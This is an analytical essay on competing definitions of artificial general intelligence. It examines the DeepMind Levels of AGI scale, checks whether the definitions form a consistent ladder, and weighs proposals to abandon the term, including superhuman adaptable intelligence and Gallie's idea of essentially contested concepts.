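The date of a definition matters as much as the author's employer. OpenAI published its definition in April 2018, more than a year before it announced its partnership with Microsoft, so it probably did not choose the wording to escape payments to Microsoft, even though the wording later had financial consequences. An audit of who gains from the definition would have reached different answers in 2018 and 2025, and would reach another in late 2026.

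Suleyman's case shows how easily an audit could mislead. He set a very high standard for AGI in his 2023 book, before he became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business in 2024. Microsoft then stood to lose rights if AGI arrived, and his description of AGI later that year, which included physical labour, would suit a company that wanted AGI to arrive late. An auditor who overlooked the book could wrongly conclude that he had adopted his employer's interest.

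An interest in the verdict doesn't make a definition false, and Aguilera Briones insists that his audit shouldn't infer people's motives from how they benefit. The same company may also want to announce AGI when it is raising money and deny it when regulators are listening.

An author's interest matters most when a definition leaves a lot to judgment. Suleyman's test leaves relatively little, because an auditor can check whether $100,000 has become $1 million, although somebody must still decide how much human help to allow. Legg's test leaves more, because if the search team finds that a system can't follow a long family argument, somebody has to decide whether most people can. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig leave almost everything to judgment because they give no minimum score.

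None of the five definitions has a working certifier that is independent of its author. The ARC Prize Foundation comes closest to being one for Shanahan's definition, since it runs private tests of learning, but it doesn't certify systems as AGI. The expert panel would have come closest for OpenAI's definition, if the contract used the one in the Charter, but OpenAI and Microsoft created the panel to settle their own obligations. Its verdict could have ended OpenAI's payments without convincing anyone who uses a different definition.

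### The limits of the audit

Aguilera Briones also scores definitions as low, partial or high on five other criteria: whether the definition leads to a clear test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies a standard of comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time. He gives the Charter "partial" on all five. He was the only scorer, and he acknowledges that nobody knows whether other people would give the same scores.

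The score for autonomy shows why that matters. He marks the Charter down because its position on autonomy is "recoverable from its structure but unstated". But the Charter's definition begins with the words "highly autonomous systems", so the position is stated. A second scorer following the same instructions might give it "high" for that reason, or keep "partial" because the Charter doesn't specify how autonomous a system must be.

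Aguilera Briones's own questions also apply to him, since he discloses that he would benefit professionally if institutions adopted his ideas. He argues that this differs from a company's interest in its own definition because his procedure doesn't declare any system to be AGI. The distinction is reasonable, but it is less reassuring when he goes beyond describing definitions and recommends what governments should do about them.

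That recommendation concerns people who have no part in writing the definitions. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate when their AGI clause no longer suited them. A government that copied OpenAI's definition into a law would have no say if OpenAI later reworded it, and would have to choose between keeping an outdated definition and adopting a new one it hadn't examined. Aguilera Briones thinks governments need enough expertise to challenge a definition written elsewhere, certify systems for themselves and reject revisions to it. He expects this to cost much less than building their own AI.

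Shared definitions have advantages, especially for small countries, which can compare their results with others' and avoid the cost of writing their own standards. Aguilera Briones objects only to adopting a definition without the means to question it. A country could, for example, use Legg's definition but appoint its own teams to search for failures, and publish in advance which failures would count.

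## Google DeepMind's levels: can one scale hold all the definitions?

A government that doesn't want to choose between definitions of AGI could place them all on a common scale. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a scale. They compared it to the standard levels of driving automation, which give carmakers and regulators a shared vocabulary for cars that partly drive themselves. A revised version of the paper keeps the scheme but renames one level. Morris and colleagues believe that levels allow many well-known definitions to coexist, and they assign a level to each of the five.

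### Six principles

The scheme rests on six principles, which Morris and colleagues drew from their review of earlier definitions:

- Capabilities, not processes: a definition should describe what a system can do. It shouldn't require human-like thinking or consciousness.
- Generality and performance: both the range of tasks and the quality of the work count.
- Cognitive and metacognitive tasks: physical skills make a system more general but aren't necessary for AGI. Learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help are.
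- Potential, not deployment: it is enough to demonstrate that the system can do the tasks.
- Ecological validity: tests should use tasks that people value in real life, including social and artistic ones, even if they are hard to score automatically.
- The path to AGI, not a single endpoint: a definition should mark several stages along the way.

### The levels

The scale has two columns. Narrow systems do a clearly defined task or set of tasks. General systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. Each column has the same six levels of performance:

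| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | The chatbots of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa | None yet |
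| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots to be Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore classed the chatbots as Emerging AGI overall and found that no system had yet reached a higher level of AGI. They would like developers to publish this mix of levels in each model's documentation, so that customers can see that a model that writes good essays may still be bad at mathematics.

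The table has no place for a general AI that performs worse than an unskilled person. The first large language models attempted almost any writing task but did most of them badly. They were AI, so they don't belong at Level 0, but they weren't good enough for Level 1.

### Grading an imagined assistant

Suppose a tester wants to grade an assistant that handles text and speech on any topic and can learn from instructions. It belongs in the general column. For each of ten tasks, the tester recruits adults who have the relevant skill. For translating a contract, these are people who know both languages. The tester then works out what percentage of them the assistant outperforms:

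| Task | Percentile among skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 99 |
| Summarising a letter | 97 |
| Translating a contract | 94 |
| Writing a short program | 93 |
| Answering questions about history | 92 |
| Finding errors in a spreadsheet | 91 |
| Explaining a chart | 70 |
| Planning a trip | 60 |
| Learning a new office procedure | 35 |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 20 |

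The assistant also does at least as well as an unskilled person at all ten tasks. It reaches the 99th percentile on one task, the 90th on six and the 50th on eight. Its level depends on how many tasks it must pass:

| Share of tasks required | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Expert AGI | It reaches the 90th percentile on six of ten |
| At least 80% | Competent AGI | It reaches the 50th percentile on eight of ten |
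| At least 90% | Emerging AGI | It reaches the 50th percentile on only eight of ten |

Morris and colleagues' remarks support different rows of this table. They define the levels by a minimum performance on "most" tasks, which would make the assistant an Expert AGI. But when they discuss testing, they expect the required share of tasks to be very high, though probably not 100%, which could make the same assistant only Emerging. They leave the exact figure to future research.

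The assistant's two weakest results are on metacognitive tasks. If a system must reach a level on these tasks to be rated at that level, the assistant is Emerging even under the "more than half" rule. Morris and colleagues ask whether some tasks should be compulsory but don't answer.

The result also depends on who operates the system during the test. Morris and colleagues thought the image generator DALL-E 2 was an Expert system in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that produced its best pictures. The principle of potential supports testing with a professional prompt writer, to find out what the system can do, but the principle of ecological validity supports testing with ordinary customers, to find out what they are likely to get.

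### The scale of autonomy

A high level doesn't oblige anyone to let a system work alone. Morris and colleagues therefore grade autonomy separately, by how people and AI divide the work:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | AI likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
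| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that acts alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

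The last column is a prediction about when each arrangement will work well. People may still prefer less autonomy than the system can handle. For example, a driving instructor needs a car that the pupil has to steer, however good self-driving cars become. At the Agent level, Morris and colleagues also assume that the system does what people want without constant oversight and consults them when necessary. A very capable system without these qualities could still be unsuitable for working alone.

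High autonomy doesn't require generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a different autonomy scale, based on how much a system can do without outside control. It puts Waymo's self-driving car at the second-highest of six grades and ChatGPT-3.5 two grades lower, although the chatbot handles a much wider range of subjects. This is a good reason to keep autonomy out of the levels of AGI, as Morris and colleagues do, but leaving it out makes OpenAI's definition, which requires autonomy, harder to place on those levels.

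### The placement of the five definitions

Morris and colleagues place the definitions at three of the levels:

| Level | Definitions |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| Competent AGI | Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman |
| Exceptional AGI, originally called Virtuoso AGI | OpenAI |

Legg co-wrote the paper, and its acknowledgements thank Shanahan and Agüera y Arcas for helpful discussions. This makes a serious misunderstanding of their views less likely, though the thanks don't show that Shanahan and Agüera y Arcas agreed with the result. Morris and colleagues are also cautious, calling Competent AGI "probably the best catch-all" for many definitions and writing only that OpenAI's definition "better matches" the Exceptional level.

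OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to "outperform humans" at most economically valuable work, but it doesn't specify which humans. An AI that does better than 60% of accountants, translators and programmers at their own work would usually beat a randomly chosen professional. That is a natural meaning of "outperform", and it requires only the Competent level. If "humans" means all humans, the AI has to be Superhuman. The 99th percentile lies between these readings, and the Charter gives no reason to choose it.

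Morris and colleagues describe OpenAI's definition as a "threshold of labor replacement" and match it with Exceptional AGI. But in their discussion of risk, they expect machines to become able to substitute for workers in more and more industries at a lower level, Expert AGI. Both statements could be true if Expert AGI replaces people in some industries and Exceptional AGI in most, but the paper doesn't explain why replacing people in most industries should need the higher level.

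The best argument for the placement probably rests on the phrase "highly autonomous". According to the autonomy table, an AI would likely have to reach the Exceptional AGI level to work alone. But this is a forecast about which systems will work well without supervision. Someone could build a less skilled system that works alone, and it might still outperform the average employee.

The levels and OpenAI's definition also differ on physical work. A system can be an Exceptional AGI without being able to lay bricks, even though bricklaying is part of the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't mean to include robotics, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. But OpenAI had published the Charter three years earlier, so the closure is weak evidence of what it meant at the time.

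**Agüera y Arcas and Norvig.** The definition in their essay may belong above Emerging AGI, the level where Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that those chatbots performed "competently" at nearly any information task within their conditions. An unskilled person doesn't translate contracts competently, so a system that lived up to the claim would be closer to Competent AGI. Placing the definition at Emerging AGI because the chatbots were rated there confuses the essay's standard with the question of whether the chatbots met it.

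Without that claim, the essay argues only that generality is enough. Emerging may then be too high, because a system that attempts everything and does it worse than an unskilled person is still general. The essay sets no minimum level of performance, so Emerging is a reasonable guess.

A system can meet Legg's usual wording without being Competent. About half of all skilled adults are below the median for their skill, yet they can still do the task. A system at the 30th percentile for writing letters, reading maps and every other common task can therefore do what people typically do, but it is below the median that Competent requires. If "most" means more than half, a Competent AGI could still be hopeless at 40% of cognitive tasks, and the search teams in Legg's own test would soon find some of them.

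Legg seems content with the approximate match. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report he co-wrote, also equates ordinary human-level AGI with Competent AGI. But what he calls full AGI, which must equal the greatest human achievements in every field, falls between two levels, Exceptional and Superhuman. It has to do better than the 99th percentile that Exceptional requires, but it doesn't have to outperform everyone, as Superhuman does.

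Shanahan's definition concerns the range of tasks a system can learn and doesn't specify a percentile. A person who learns chess, Spanish and bookkeeping but stays below average at all three has still learned them. To assign the definition to a level, an evaluator has to decide how good the system must become and how much practice it may have. Emerging, Competent and Expert are all consistent with what Shanahan wrote.

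**Suleyman.** The Competent level is meant for ACI. In the same book, Suleyman describes AGI as better than the smartest humans at all cognitive skills, which puts it at the Superhuman level. A table that lists only "Suleyman: Competent" could make readers think he expects much less of AGI than he does.

ACI doesn't fit the Competent level well either. Few online sellers could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, so the test requires far more than median skill at business. But it requires much less breadth than Competent AGI, since an AI can pass without being able to teach history or comfort a friend.

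### What a ladder needs

Even rough placements can be useful if the order is right. Swimming badges, for example, can be ranked by distance because anyone who can swim 1,000 metres can also swim 100. A cycling badge doesn't belong on the same scale, because many good cyclists can't swim.

The condition can be written in terms of sets:

If definition H is above definition L, then {systems that meet H} ⊆ {systems that meet L}

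The symbol ⊆ means that every member of the set on the left is also in the set on the right. A single system that meets H but not L is enough to show that the definitions don't form a ladder.

The levels pass this test, provided the tasks, the people and the required share stay the same. A system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults at a task also outperforms 50% of them. But the definitions Morris and colleagues assign to the levels fail it, as three imagined systems show.

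The frozen model outperforms 99% of workers at 60% of paid work, including translation, tax returns and programming. Its developers never update it, and it keeps no notes. If someone spends a month teaching it a company's claims procedure, it retains none of it in the next conversation. It meets OpenAI's definition but not Shanahan's, because people can learn many things that take longer than one session and the model can't.

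A model with what Hendrycks and colleagues call amnesia could still meet OpenAI's definition, which requires only "most" work. Although the model would be a poor choice for looking after a client for ten years, an employer can attach the background documents to each new tax return. Its knowledge would go out of date when the tax rules changed, but it would have met the definition before then.

The fast learner knows very little at release. Given as much practice as a person needs, it can learn any task that people can learn, and it typically reaches the 40th percentile of skilled adults. It meets Shanahan's definition. But on its first day it can't translate a letter, and no prompt will help, because it needs months of lessons. It therefore fails Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, which is supposedly one level lower. Even after years of study, its skills would be too weak for the Competent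 level.

The trading agent buys and resells underpriced watches on a retail website, reliably turning $100,000 into $1 million within six months. It passes Suleyman's test as Morris and colleagues describe it. But because it can't do anything else, it belongs in the narrow column and fails the definition of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig.

| System | Definition it meets | Lower-placed definition it fails |
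|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | OpenAI (Exceptional) | Shanahan (Competent) |
| Fast learner | Shanahan (Competent) | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (Emerging) |
| Trading agent | Suleyman's test (Competent) | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (Emerging) |

Suleyman could object that the agent never designed a product or negotiated with a factory, and that ACI means handling many kinds of complex goals. If so, the example wouldn't count against the concept of ACI, but it would show that making the million doesn't prove a system is an ACI. The concept and the test would then need separate places on the scale.

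### Learning as part of generality

The scheme's best reply to the frozen-model objection is that its general column requires metacognitive abilities such as learning new skills, which Morris and colleagues call key prerequisites for generality. A system that can't learn would therefore be a narrow AI, however many tasks it did well. It couldn't be an Exceptional AGI, so it wouldn't be a counterexample to the scale.

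This reply defends the levels, but not the placement of OpenAI's definition at Exceptional AGI. The Charter doesn't mention learning, so if Exceptional AGI requires it, a system could meet OpenAI's definition without being an Exceptional AGI. Morris and colleagues could reasonably recommend adding a learning condition to the Charter, since no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance, but the result would be a new definition.

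It is also unclear whether the general column excludes the frozen model. Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 in that column, although it could learn only within a conversation and a user's lessons didn't change its weights. If that was enough to make ChatGPT general, it should be enough for a frozen model that can pick up a new card game from the prompt. The frozen model would then be an Exceptional AGI if the 60% of paid work it can do covered most cognitive tasks, but it would still fail Shanahan's definition because it couldn't learn anything that takes months.

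Requiring lasting learning would solve this problem but change the grades for 2023. Burnell and colleagues think AI should be able to gain new skills and keep them over time, and they note that many current systems learn only during training or within a prompt. Under that rule, the chatbots of 2023 would move to the narrow column, next to Deep Blue, even though they could discuss almost any subject.

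A separate scale for learning would avoid both results. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) assess AI agents on five dimensions, including autonomy and, separately, learning and adaptation. With separate scales for performance and learning, the frozen model would score high on performance and low on learning, and the fast learner would do the reverse, so neither would have to rank above the other.

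### What the scheme leaves open

Morris and colleagues don't provide a list of tasks. They want researchers from many fields and organisations to develop one, covering language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity. They also want it to be a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do.

Adding new tasks makes it harder to train a system for the test, but it can also change the grades of systems already tested. If testers added three tasks that the imagined assistant does at the 40th percentile, the assistant would reach the 90th percentile on six of thirteen tasks instead of six of ten. Under the "more than half" rule, it would drop from Expert to Competent without having changed. Testers should therefore report each grade with the version of the task list they used.

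Morris and colleagues also give two rules that can conflict. They write that a tester can show a system isn't an AGI at a given level just by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. But they also let a system qualify if it passes most of the benchmark. Most adults ask for help when they should, but the imagined assistant rarely does, so it fails by the first rule and passes by the second. A sensible compromise would be to allow failures at unusual tasks but not at common ones that other work depends on, though someone would still have to decide which tasks those are.

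An AI's rating also depends on which tools the people it is compared with can use. Morris and colleagues leave open whether those people should have AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For example, they would compare a self-driving car with a person driving a car that has modern safety features, since that is what it would replace. But if accountants can use their software in the comparison, and that software improves every year, an AI that stays the same will fall to a lower percentile.

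Genewein and colleagues deal with a similar problem by limiting the human experts to the technology of 2010. To count as a superintelligence in their sense, a system must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should be about ten times faster. Without the date limit, people could in principle match any superintelligence by building one and letting it do the task.

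This standard for superintelligence is higher than the top of the 2023 scale, which requires a system to outperform every individual but not large groups. An AI that is better than any single mathematician, lawyer or engineer but can't match a whole research field would be superintelligent only by the 2023 standard. Genewein and colleagues also say that a system at the level of human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. On the 2023 scale, that system would be an Expert or Exceptional AGI.

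Aguilera Briones rates the levels as a possible public standard. He gives them "high" for generality and for explaining the role of autonomy, but only "partial" for having a clear test, specifying the comparison group and keeping a stable meaning. His ratings for autonomy and testing seem fair, because the scheme has a separate autonomy scale but only describes what a future benchmark should be like. His "high" for generality credits Morris and colleagues for making breadth an explicit part of the scheme, but doesn't reflect how coarsely they measure it.

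### Generality in degrees

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. That range is a matter of degree, but their table has only two columns, narrow and general. A program that plays one game and a program that plays a hundred both count as narrow, and a chatbot that is good at half of all cognitive tasks is in the general column with one that is good at nearly all of them.

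Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore divide generality into six grades:

| Grade | Range of tasks | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | None | None |
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| G.2 | A group of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several areas that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most areas of human cognitive work | None |
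| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None |

This scale separates systems that the two columns group together. For example, Morris and colleagues count both AlphaGo and AlphaZero as narrow, but AlphaZero is clearly more general because it mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It would fit G.2.

The middle grades are still wide. G.3 includes both a system that can handle three areas and one that can handle almost half of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools above ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy, effect on its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it can pursue, but give both G.3 for generality. Either the newer model was no more general, or the scale is too coarse to show the difference.

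The top grade, G.5, is too strict for most purposes. No person can do every human cognitive task, so a system at G.5 would be closer in ability to all of humanity than to one person. Legg's and Shanahan's definitions don't require that much.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also don't specify how well a system must do a task. ChatGPT-3.5 can "operate successfully" in translation by the standard of a tourist but not by that of a court interpreter. Their grades therefore can't replace the levels of performance. A tester could combine the two approaches by reporting how many tasks a system can do at each standard. For the imagined assistant, the result would be:

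| Standard | Share of the ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Unskilled person | 100% |
| 50th percentile of skilled adults | 80% |
| 90th percentile | 60% |
| 99th percentile | 10% |

Readers could then apply their own threshold. Someone who requires the 50th percentile on 75% of tasks would accept the assistant, but someone who requires it on 90% would not. The table still wouldn't show how well the assistant learns, so the tester should report that separately.

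### Percentiles of different people

Google DeepMind's newer work also uses percentiles, but testers can't convert them directly into levels. Burnell and colleagues rank a system against a general sample of adults, while the levels compare it only with adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and Legg co-wrote both the newer paper and the one that defined the levels.

One can calculate the size of the difference under a simple assumption. Let s be the share of the general sample that has a skill, and suppose that everyone without it does worse than the system. Then:

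Percentile in the general sample = (1 − s) + s × percentile among skilled people

A system at the 50th percentile of skilled people, the minimum for Competent, would get the following results:

| Share of adults with the skill | Percentile in the general sample |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50th |
| 50% | 75th |
| 10% | 95th |
| 2% | 99th |

If only 10% of adults can read music, a system at the 85th percentile of all adults may not outperform anyone who can.

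Morris and colleagues don't always compare systems with skilled adults, as their own rule requires. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than "most people are able to draw". If they had compared it with people who have learned to draw, it might have got a lower level. Genewein and colleagues also leave out the word "skilled" when they equate Competent AGI with "median human-level" performance and place AGI at roughly the median of today's humans.

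The two methods also combine results differently. The 2023 scale requires the 50th percentile only on "most" tasks, so a system with excellent reasoning and a terrible memory could be rated Competent and still show a serious weakness in the 2026 profile of ten faculties. To convert the profile into a level, testers would have to choose tasks that use each faculty and run them again with people who have the necessary skills.

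## Proposals to drop or replace the term

Some researchers doubt that a better definition or scale would help, because they think AGI is the wrong thing to aim for. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) calls AGI undefinable, although he had recently written a short book titled *Artificial General Intelligence*. He asks what "everything" means if AGI is a system that can do everything. That is a good question for people who use the term loosely, but none of the five definitions requires a system to do everything.

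Another objection is that general intelligence doesn't exist. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares it to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from things as they burned. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) replies that AGI belongs to economics. This works at least for OpenAI's definition, because an employer can find out which jobs a system can do even if "general intelligence" names nothing real.

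### Six problems with AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their "north-star goal", the single aim that guides the whole field. They describe six problems that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Bad science: a vague goal makes claims hard to refute. Researchers have claimed, for example, that a model shows "imagination" because it can link objects to a wider scene.
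- Presumed neutrality: researchers treat a choice of values as a purely technical matter.
- Goal lottery: luck, money or fashion decides which goals researchers pursue. The AI industry once bet heavily on expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, and neglected deep learning for decades.
- Generality debt: developers put off deciding what a system is for, because they expect it to be able to do anything.
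- Exclusion: the communities that AI will affect, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals.

Disagreement over definitions contributes to several of these problems. Suppose a company announces that its new model is a step towards AGI because it solves more puzzles. A critic objects that the model still can't remember a conversation, and the company answers that memory isn't part of its definition. No result can prove the company wrong if it chooses the definition after seeing the result. The choice also looks technical, but it implies that solving puzzles matters more than remembering a customer. Investors may fund the work with a third definition in mind.

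Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods instead of putting most computing power into one, and let more communities and disciplines help choose the goals. If researchers still want a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

That fallback is even vaguer than AGI, since the makers of a cancer drug, a chess tutor and a companion chatbot could all claim to be pursuing it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reply that people already have reliable ways to find out whether a product helps its users, but those ways work because they examine one product and one need at a time. They therefore depend on the first recommendation, to set specific goals, rather than on the fallback.

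Their case rests on examples and earlier criticism, so it doesn't show how much harm the goal itself causes. Before most companies talked about AGI, researchers were already competing for top scores on narrow tasks, such as recognising images, and they would probably continue if the term disappeared. Large companies would still own most of the computing power. Dropping the term would help most with the first two problems, because people would have to say what they were claiming.

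Better definitions might achieve the same thing, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out. They answer that people attach utopian hopes and dystopian fears to "intelligence" and "generality" however carefully anyone defines them. This is a good reason to avoid the words in a press release, but a weaker reason to avoid them in a test that lists its tasks. In a conference summary of the paper, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues make the milder claim that contested ideas are a problem only if people ignore the tensions, which is compatible with keeping the term.

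### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, also rejects AGI but proposes another single goal to replace it.

Goldfeder and colleagues begin by claiming that human intelligence isn't general. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks their survival depended on, and that people overlook other tasks because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that aren't particularly hard to write. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

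Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. The reply is sound, because we can infer little about what a person will learn in practice from what a brain could learn with unlimited time.

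Goldfeder and colleagues then require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and reject seven entries in a table:

| Definition | Verdict | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition isn't general |
| OpenAI's Charter, as Morris and colleagues quote it | Not consistent | It covers only economically valuable tasks |
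| Hassabis: pretty much any cognitive task humans can do | Not consistent | It covers only human tasks, and no physical ones |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Not consistent | He admits that human cognition is general only "in a limited sense" |
| Morris and colleagues: broad range and human-level performance | Not feasible | Finite resources don't allow it |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Finite resources don't allow strong ability in every computable environment |
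| OpenAI's Charter, quoted directly | Not assessable | The list of tasks to test keeps growing |

Goldfeder and colleagues list the Charter's definition twice, with different verdicts. They explain that some definitions fail for several reasons, but a reader could easily mistake the two entries for separate definitions.

Goldfeder and colleagues' verdict on Legg and Hutter is doubtful. It relies partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, roughly that no learning method beats all others on average across every possible problem. That average treats all problems as equally likely, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple environments far more weight. Legg and Hutter's formula also has no pass mark, so an agent can get a score without being strong everywhere. Goldfeder and colleagues add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. But a system can use what it learns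 on one task for others, just as a child who learns to read doesn't need a separate supply of energy for every book.

Their replacement, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), is AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's measure, but they reject his view that human intelligence should be the benchmark.

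SAI has some of the faults they find in other definitions. "Any task humans can do" is also a growing list, so a tester can time only a sample of it. They set no speed that counts as fast enough, and the ranking of two systems can depend on how the tester averages their times. Suppose two systems each learn ten new tasks to the same standard:

| | Each of nine tasks | Tenth task | Mean time | Median time |
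|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 hour | 1,000 hours | about 101 hours | 1 hour |
| System B | 50 hours | 50 hours | 50 hours | 50 hours |

System A adapts faster by the median and System B by the mean. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, but mention economic value and social agreement as possible answers. Choosing economic value raises much the same questions as applying the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

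They sum up their case for specialisation with the slogan that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds laundry. Yet they allow that one system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. If such a system could do both jobs, it would be general in the sense that matters to Legg or Shanahan, whatever its internal structure.

### Why the objection misses Legg and Shanahan

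The table includes Legg and Hutter's formula but omits both Legg's human-level definition and Shanahan's definition. Neither omitted definition implies that people can do everything. Legg's requires a system to do what people can typically do, and Shanahan's requires it to be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. A system that can't beat Carlsen at chess or echolocate like a bat can still meet both definitions.

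The charge of inconsistency therefore applies to the word "general", not to what the definitions require. If Legg had called his idea "human-range AI", the contradiction would disappear without changing any of the tests. Both definitions also describe something feasible in principle, since people already do it. Shanahan's definition does well on the third criterion too, because Goldfeder and colleagues say that definitions based on learning have a clear measure, speed. Any system that meets the first half of their SAI definition would also meet Shanahan's.

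Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the reply that their objection is only about words. They answer that the wrong word leads researchers to imitate humans, which is too limited a goal for AI. This may be true for a laboratory that wants to predict how proteins fold. But the human range is the right one for someone who wants to know whether AI could take over a clerk's job, because they have to compare it with what clerks do.

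### An essentially contested concept

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) gave a different explanation for why some arguments about words never end. He imagined a sport like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and a third for spin. The champions are the team that plays best, and each team's supporters believe that theirs does. A brilliant match can give a wavering supporter a good reason to change sides, but no general rule can settle whether speed matters more than direction.

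Gallie thought that people use words such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice" to praise as well as to describe. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that "intelligence" and "AGI" also combine description with a value judgement. For example, someone who counts planning a trip towards AGI, but not making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, has to decide which abilities matter.

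Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. AGI meets some better than others:

| Condition | AGI |
|---|---|
| The word credits a valued achievement | Mostly; even people who fear AGI would consider it a great technical feat |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes: breadth, performance, learning and autonomy |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes: Shanahan stresses learning, OpenAI paid work |
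| Its standards may change in unpredictable ways | Yes: chatbots raised questions about memory that early definitions don't answer |
| Users know that others dispute their use | Often, but some speakers assume everyone shares their meaning |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between uses improves the achievement | Possibly: Chollet's criticism of skill as a measure led to new tests |

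Aguilera Briones also finds a partial fit, and leaves the sixth condition open. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the human mind, the obvious candidate for the original example, as a standard. The human mind also isn't an achievement that rival groups try to continue, as political movements do with the French Revolution.

Gallie used the last two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones, in which people use one word for two different ideas. Some of the argument over AGI is confusion of this kind. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft's reported $100 billion profit test and Legg's definition apply the term to different achievements.

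Replacing the word "AGI" with a description often shows which kind of dispute it is. Suppose two people argue over whether the imagined frozen model is AGI. One means "outperforms people at most paid work", which it does, and the other means "can learn whatever people can", which it can't. Once they explain this, they may agree about everything the model can do. If they still disagree about which of the two abilities a public laboratory should fund, they disagree about values, and another benchmark won't settle it. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) describes similar arguments among medical teachers over "professionalism", in which people argue passionately and offer evidence but rarely converge.

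Gallie didn't conclude that people should give up contested words. He hoped they would argue better once they saw their opponents' uses of a word as a permanent source of useful criticism. But he warned that competition between these uses might do more harm than good.

### Reasons to keep the term

A shared goal can help people coordinate, especially against a danger. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept in a footnote that strong consensus may be crucial in some cases, such as the response to the climate crisis. People who think AGI could be as dangerous can argue that the same exception applies. A warning about AGI can also be useful without an exact threshold, although a rule about what is allowed needs one.

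The term's vagueness can even help when a system is far from meeting any definition. In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, Willison suggested in January 2024 that telling people "ChatGPT isn't AGI" would stop them from confusing it with the all-knowing machines of science fiction. The advice is less useful for newer systems that meet some definitions and fail others.

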